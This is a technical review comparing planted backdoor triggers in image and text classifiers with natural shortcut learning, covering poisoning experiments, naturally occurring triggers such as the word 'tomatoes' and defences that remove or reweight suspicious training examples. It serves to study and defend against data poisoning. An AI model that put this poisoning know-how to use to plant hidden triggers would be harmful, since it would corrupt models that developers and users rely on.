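In one experiment, researchers added a small red square to 1% of the images in CIFAR-10 and changed the labels of those images to a single class. They then trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. The more images with the square a network had trained on, the higher its output for other images with the square. Its output for clean images did not change with the number of images with the square in its training data.

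Khaddaj and colleagues formally assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature with the same number of supporting examples, when a fixed share of those examples (usually half) is in the training subset. They argue that if the attack succeeds, the output must be low when the subset contains no stamped images and high when it contains all of them, so s(k) must be large somewhere in between.

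However, it may not be large at the halfway point. In the earlier linear model, the output for a stamped image rises quickly over the first 100 poisoned examples and then levels off, so more examples add almost no strength to a trigger that the network has already learned well.

This happened in one of their eight experiments, where 5% of the images were poisoned. Half the dataset contained about 1,250 stamped images, and adding more made no difference. Their estimate of the trigger's strength at each image barely separated stamped images from clean ones, scoring 60.9 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. When they used 30% of the dataset instead of half, the score rose to 99.34. In the other seven experiments, the score was at least 97.0.

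These scores show that stamped images affect each other more than they affect clean images, but not how the trigger compares with natural features. The defence itself is a better test of this. It searches for groups of training images that strongly support each other, without knowing which are poisoned, and ranks images by how often they appear in those groups. This ranking scored between 74.4 and 95.5. After the defence removed the top 10% of images (20% in the experiment above), retrained networks correctly classified 83% to 85% of stamped test images, compared with 11% to 76% before. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

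A natural feature could still be stronger than the trigger if the trigger is faint, if the network has already fully learned the trigger, or if the natural feature is rare but decisive. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because one more photograph of the breed helps the network a lot, while one more photograph with sky in it hardly matters. They argue that any feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to flag the planted trigger rather than that feature. This is reasonable if the aim is to remove everything an attacker could exploit. But a dog's appearance is legitimate evidence of its breed, and deleting photographs of the rare breed would make the network worse at its task.

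### Backdoors that nobody planted

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for triggers in 56 ordinary models downloaded from the internet. Most classified images, 14 processed text and two analysed computer code. For each kind of planted trigger, they looked for a similar change to the input, no larger than the planted version, that would make the model assign most images to one class. They found 315 such natural backdoors, at least one in every model. Existing scanners, designed for planted triggers, found at most 65.

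Some triggers were very small. A patch covering 0.9% of the image made one ImageNet network assign the target class to 93.82% of the validation images. In a model that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the prediction for 90% of test samples.

Across 20 CIFAR-10 networks, the average success rate was 99.95% for composite triggers, 88% for patches, 86% for blended overlays and 69% for faint stripes, but only 31.5% for warping. These averages use the most successful target class for each network. The composite result is unsurprising because that trigger replaces half the picture with part of an image from another class. It also fits the small angle that Zhang and colleagues measured for planted composite triggers, which suggested that these triggers reuse many features of the clean task.

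Tao and colleagues attribute natural shortcuts mainly to the training data. They built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks and tested them on five others with different designs. Most of the triggers still worked more than 70% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance.

A natural backdoor may not be a shortcut, though. An optimiser found these patterns by searching for whatever changed the prediction, and some may not occur in any training image. The transfer between networks suggests that the data made the networks sensitive to similar patterns, but it doesn't show which rule in the data, if any, they learned.

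Natural backdoors also seem less separate from the clean task than planted ones. Pruning neurons that are inactive on clean images can remove a planted backdoor, but it hardly affected the natural ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting backdoors, warns that natural weaknesses may make an untouched model look tampered with, so a detector would raise a false alarm.

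### How triggers differ from shortcuts

| | Planted trigger | Natural shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| How reliably it predicts the label | Every stamped training example has the target label | Usually has exceptions, such as blond men in CelebA |
| How many examples carry it | Few, often between 0.1% and 10% of the data | Often most of a class |
| How easy it is to extract | The attacker decides; often a fixed pattern | Varies, from a colour to the style of a hospital's scans |
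| Whether it contradicts the true label | Usually, except in clean-label attacks | Only in the exceptions |

The difference in the last row affects learning the most. In a dirty-label attack, the network can't fit the stamped images by recognising the objects in them. When a landbird stands in front of a forest, the network could use either the bird or the background to get the right answer. Ordinary backdoor experiments therefore show how a network learns a cue it needs. Natural shortcuts raise the question of why a network relies on one cue when another would do, and clean-label attacks are a closer comparison for studying that.

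### Debiasing with the same signal

Research on natural shortcuts also found a difference in speed. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured the MNIST digits so that each digit had its own colour in 99% of the training images. A network trained on these images to recognise the digit was right 50.34% of the time on test images in which colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.41% after training on data without the correlation.

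When they reversed the task to predicting the colour, accuracy was 99.97%, although the digit predicted the colour just as well as the colour had predicted the digit. The same thing happened with a version of CIFAR-10 in which each class usually had its own kind of image corruption. A correlation therefore misled the network only when it involved something easier to learn than the task.

When the shortcut was easier, the training loss on images that followed it soon fell to almost zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first and fell only later. When the shortcut was harder, the two loss curves were almost identical. The initial rise makes sense because a network that has begun to use colour does worse on digits in the wrong colour. Unstamped images in a poisoned dataset have no grid, so learning the grid need not raise their loss.

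Nam and colleagues used this difference to train two networks at once. One is meant to learn only the shortcut. Its loss is

(1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability that it gives to the recorded label and q is a number between 0 and 1. Compared with cross-entropy, this multiplies each image's gradient by p^q. If q is 0.5, an image with p = 0.9 keeps 95% of its gradient and one with p = 0.01 keeps 10%, so whatever the network learns early gets reinforced. At q = 1 the loss is 1 − p, which is the loss that HARVEY uses to pick out suspicious images, apart from a constant factor.

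The other network learns the real task. It trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but each image has the weight

(loss of the biased network) / (loss of the biased network + loss of the second network)

An image that the biased network fits easily gets a low weight, and an exception gets a weight close to 1. The table shows accuracy on balanced test images. Group DRO, the comparison method, needs a label for the colour or corruption of every training image.

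| Dataset | Training images that follow the shortcut | Ordinary training | Nam and colleagues | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% |
| Coloured MNIST | 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 45.2% | 60.0% | 53.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 17.9% | 31.7% | 29.3% |

On CelebA, where gender was the shortcut for hair colour, accuracy on the exceptions rose from 52.5% to 81.2%.

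The method failed when the biased network was trained with ordinary cross-entropy. On coloured MNIST with 99% of images following the shortcut, this version reached 49.90% accuracy, no better than ordinary training, while the full method reached 74.01%. Like Anti-Backdoor Learning without its loss floor, this version relied on a natural difference in learning speed that was too small to sort the images.

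### When early fitting identifies a shortcut

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Learning from Failure* (2020) objected that quickly learned cues are not always unwanted. For example, colour is the right cue to learn if the task is to name colours rather than read digits. Someone has to know which cue is unwanted, because the training loss doesn't contain that information.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition under which early loss does separate images that follow a shortcut from the exceptions. If a share α of the examples follows the shortcut, the condition is

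(strength of the shortcut)·(2α − 1) > strength of the core feature

where the core feature is the one that really determines the label. They prove, for a very wide network and a simple model of the data, that the expected loss early in training is then below log 2 for examples that follow the shortcut and above log 2 for exceptions. Log 2 is the loss of a network that has learned nothing about two equally likely classes.

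A linear classifier shows where the condition comes from. After one gradient step from zero, the core feature adds its squared length to every example's margin. The shortcut adds 2α − 1 times its own squared length for examples that follow it and subtracts the same amount for the exceptions. The exceptions therefore have a negative margin only if the shortcut's contribution is larger than the core feature's. If this condition fails, they also start with a positive margin, and an image may have a low loss just because its core feature is clear.

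By this condition, a shortcut with α = 0.95 needs a squared length only 1.11 times that of the core feature, whereas the trigger in the earlier one-step calculation with 5% poisoning needed a squared length 18 times that of the core feature. The shortcut needs less because it appears, in one form or another, in every example.

Even when the condition holds, a low early loss is weak evidence about the core feature. Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds, contains both typical and hard-to-recognise birds. Fazla and Hashemi found that a network's response to the background alone developed much faster than its response to the bird alone. An image of a hard-to-recognise bird on its usual background can therefore count as easy. To address this, they train one network on the shortcut and a second on what the first leaves unexplained, and score the difficulty of the background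 and the bird separately.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies what happens later in training. Its inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is positive when the first two numbers differ. Neither number predicts the label alone. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of examples, and the rest are noise.

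A two-layer network provably learns the shortcut first. Early on, its responses to the shortcut and to the real rule both grow exponentially, but the shortcut gets an additional push that is larger by a factor of roughly √d. Gradient starvation then slows learning of the real rule. If λ is small enough compared with 1/log d, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions, even after enough training to learn the real rule had there been no shortcut.

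With more exceptions, the network can recover. In a simplified version with one neuron, its response to the real rule grows at a rate of

2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ)

which is 0.44 when 20% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are. In simulations with enough exceptions, some neurons picked up the real rule later in training while others kept the shortcut.

This matters for Just Train Twice, a method that trains a network briefly and treats the images it gets wrong as exceptions. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that if training stops before the network has learned the shortcut, its mistakes may have little to do with the exceptions. If training stops too late, the network may have fitted the exceptions too. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) follows the earlier practice of stopping after one epoch and assumes that the resulting network is strongly biased. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) notes that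 the results of such methods depend heavily on how well the first network captures the shortcut.

The signal disappears if a shortcut has no exceptions. *BiasEdit* (2026) reports that existing debiasing methods then often do worse than random guessing on test images that break the shortcut. Its method avoids this by editing images to create exceptions. A trigger with no exceptions is less of a problem because the unstamped images still teach the network the real task.

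Recent results are also evidence against applying debiasing automatically. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) compared methods on UrbanCars, a dataset with several shortcuts, using image features from a frozen pretrained model. Most methods had lower accuracy on the worst group than a linear classifier without debiasing. Shortcuts also don't have to appear early. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines them without reference to timing and treats those that typically emerge early as one class.

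### Penalties, simplicity and size

How quickly a model learns a shortcut doesn't determine how much the finished model relies on it. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) calculate that reliance for linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Each input has a core part and a correlated spurious part, such as a boat and the blue water behind it.

As in their 2024 paper, they swap in an unrelated core, such as a truck, and measure reliance on the shortcut as the covariance between the model's new output and the original label ("boat"). With many inputs and examples, this covariance is close to a sum over the numbers in the spurious part, where each term is the weight the trained model typically gives a number times that number's covariance with the label.

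A case with one core number and one spurious number, worked out here as an illustration, shows how the penalty matters. If both have variance 1 and their correlation is r, the sum is

r²τ / ((1 + τ)² − r²)

where τ is an effective penalty that grows with the one the experimenter chooses. With r = 0.9, reliance is 0 without a penalty, 0.20 at τ = 0.1, 0.28 at τ = 0.5 and 0.07 at τ = 10. A moderate penalty creates reliance because two medium-sized weights on correlated inputs are cheaper than one large weight. A very strong penalty shrinks everything. A weaker correlation also reduces reliance, to 0.06 for r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5.

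Simplicity affects reliance through the variance of the spurious part. In the example with r = 0.9 and τ = 0.5, doubling the size of the spurious number raises reliance from 0.28 to 0.46. For images, Bombari and Mondelli call a background simple if most of its variance lies in a few directions. When they spread the variance of CIFAR-10 backgrounds more evenly, models that told boats from trucks relied less on the backgrounds.

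Tuning the penalty to maximise accuracy won't remove the shortcut. With enough data, the penalty that minimises the ordinary test loss lies in the range where reliance on the shortcut is positive and still rising. Blue water helps to predict boats as long as the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs.

Bombari and Mondelli prove that overparameterisation acts like an extra penalty on large weights in a network with a frozen random first layer and many more features than training examples. The network's predictions are almost the same as those of linear regression with a positive penalty, even if the network is trained without one. The extra penalty is larger when there are few training examples relative to the number of input values and when the activation function is far from linear. In one experiment, the penalty was about 0.05 with a standard activation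 function, and the model relied on the spurious part of the input. With a nearly linear activation function, the penalty was about 0.005 and this reliance almost vanished.

Unlike Sagawa and colleagues' result, this one doesn't require extra weight on rare groups. It also doesn't imply that reliance on the shortcut keeps growing with network size. Without an explicit penalty, the formula for the extra penalty doesn't include the number of features, so widening an already very wide network should change little.

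### What carries over from triggers

The explanation for why networks learn triggers early carries over best to natural shortcuts. Triggers and shortcuts both gain an advantage when many examples push the weights in the same direction and the features of the real task are weaker or more varied. Learned shortcuts probably also persist as triggers do. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, which used very small networks, the networks kept the shortcut after learning the real rule, much as a BadNets backdoor survived 100 epochs of clean training.

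Results on regularisation don't transfer from backdoors to natural shortcuts. A weaker penalty on large weights made Cinà and colleagues' classifiers learn a backdoor more readily, but it can reduce reliance on a shortcut in Bombari and Mondelli's linear model, where the core feature alone can explain the labels.

Removing suspicious examples also works much better against triggers than against natural shortcuts. A defender can often delete every poisoned image and lose only a tenth of the dataset. Images that follow a natural shortcut have correct labels and may make up most of the data, so defenses usually have to reweight or rebalance them instead.

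A 100% attack success rate does not imply that networks will follow natural shortcuts as consistently. The attacker labels the poisoned examples so that the network learns to let the trigger override the object. In natural data, the network can learn to rely on the object from exceptions, where the shortcut appears with an object from a different class. How much it learns from them depends on how many there are and how hard the real task is.
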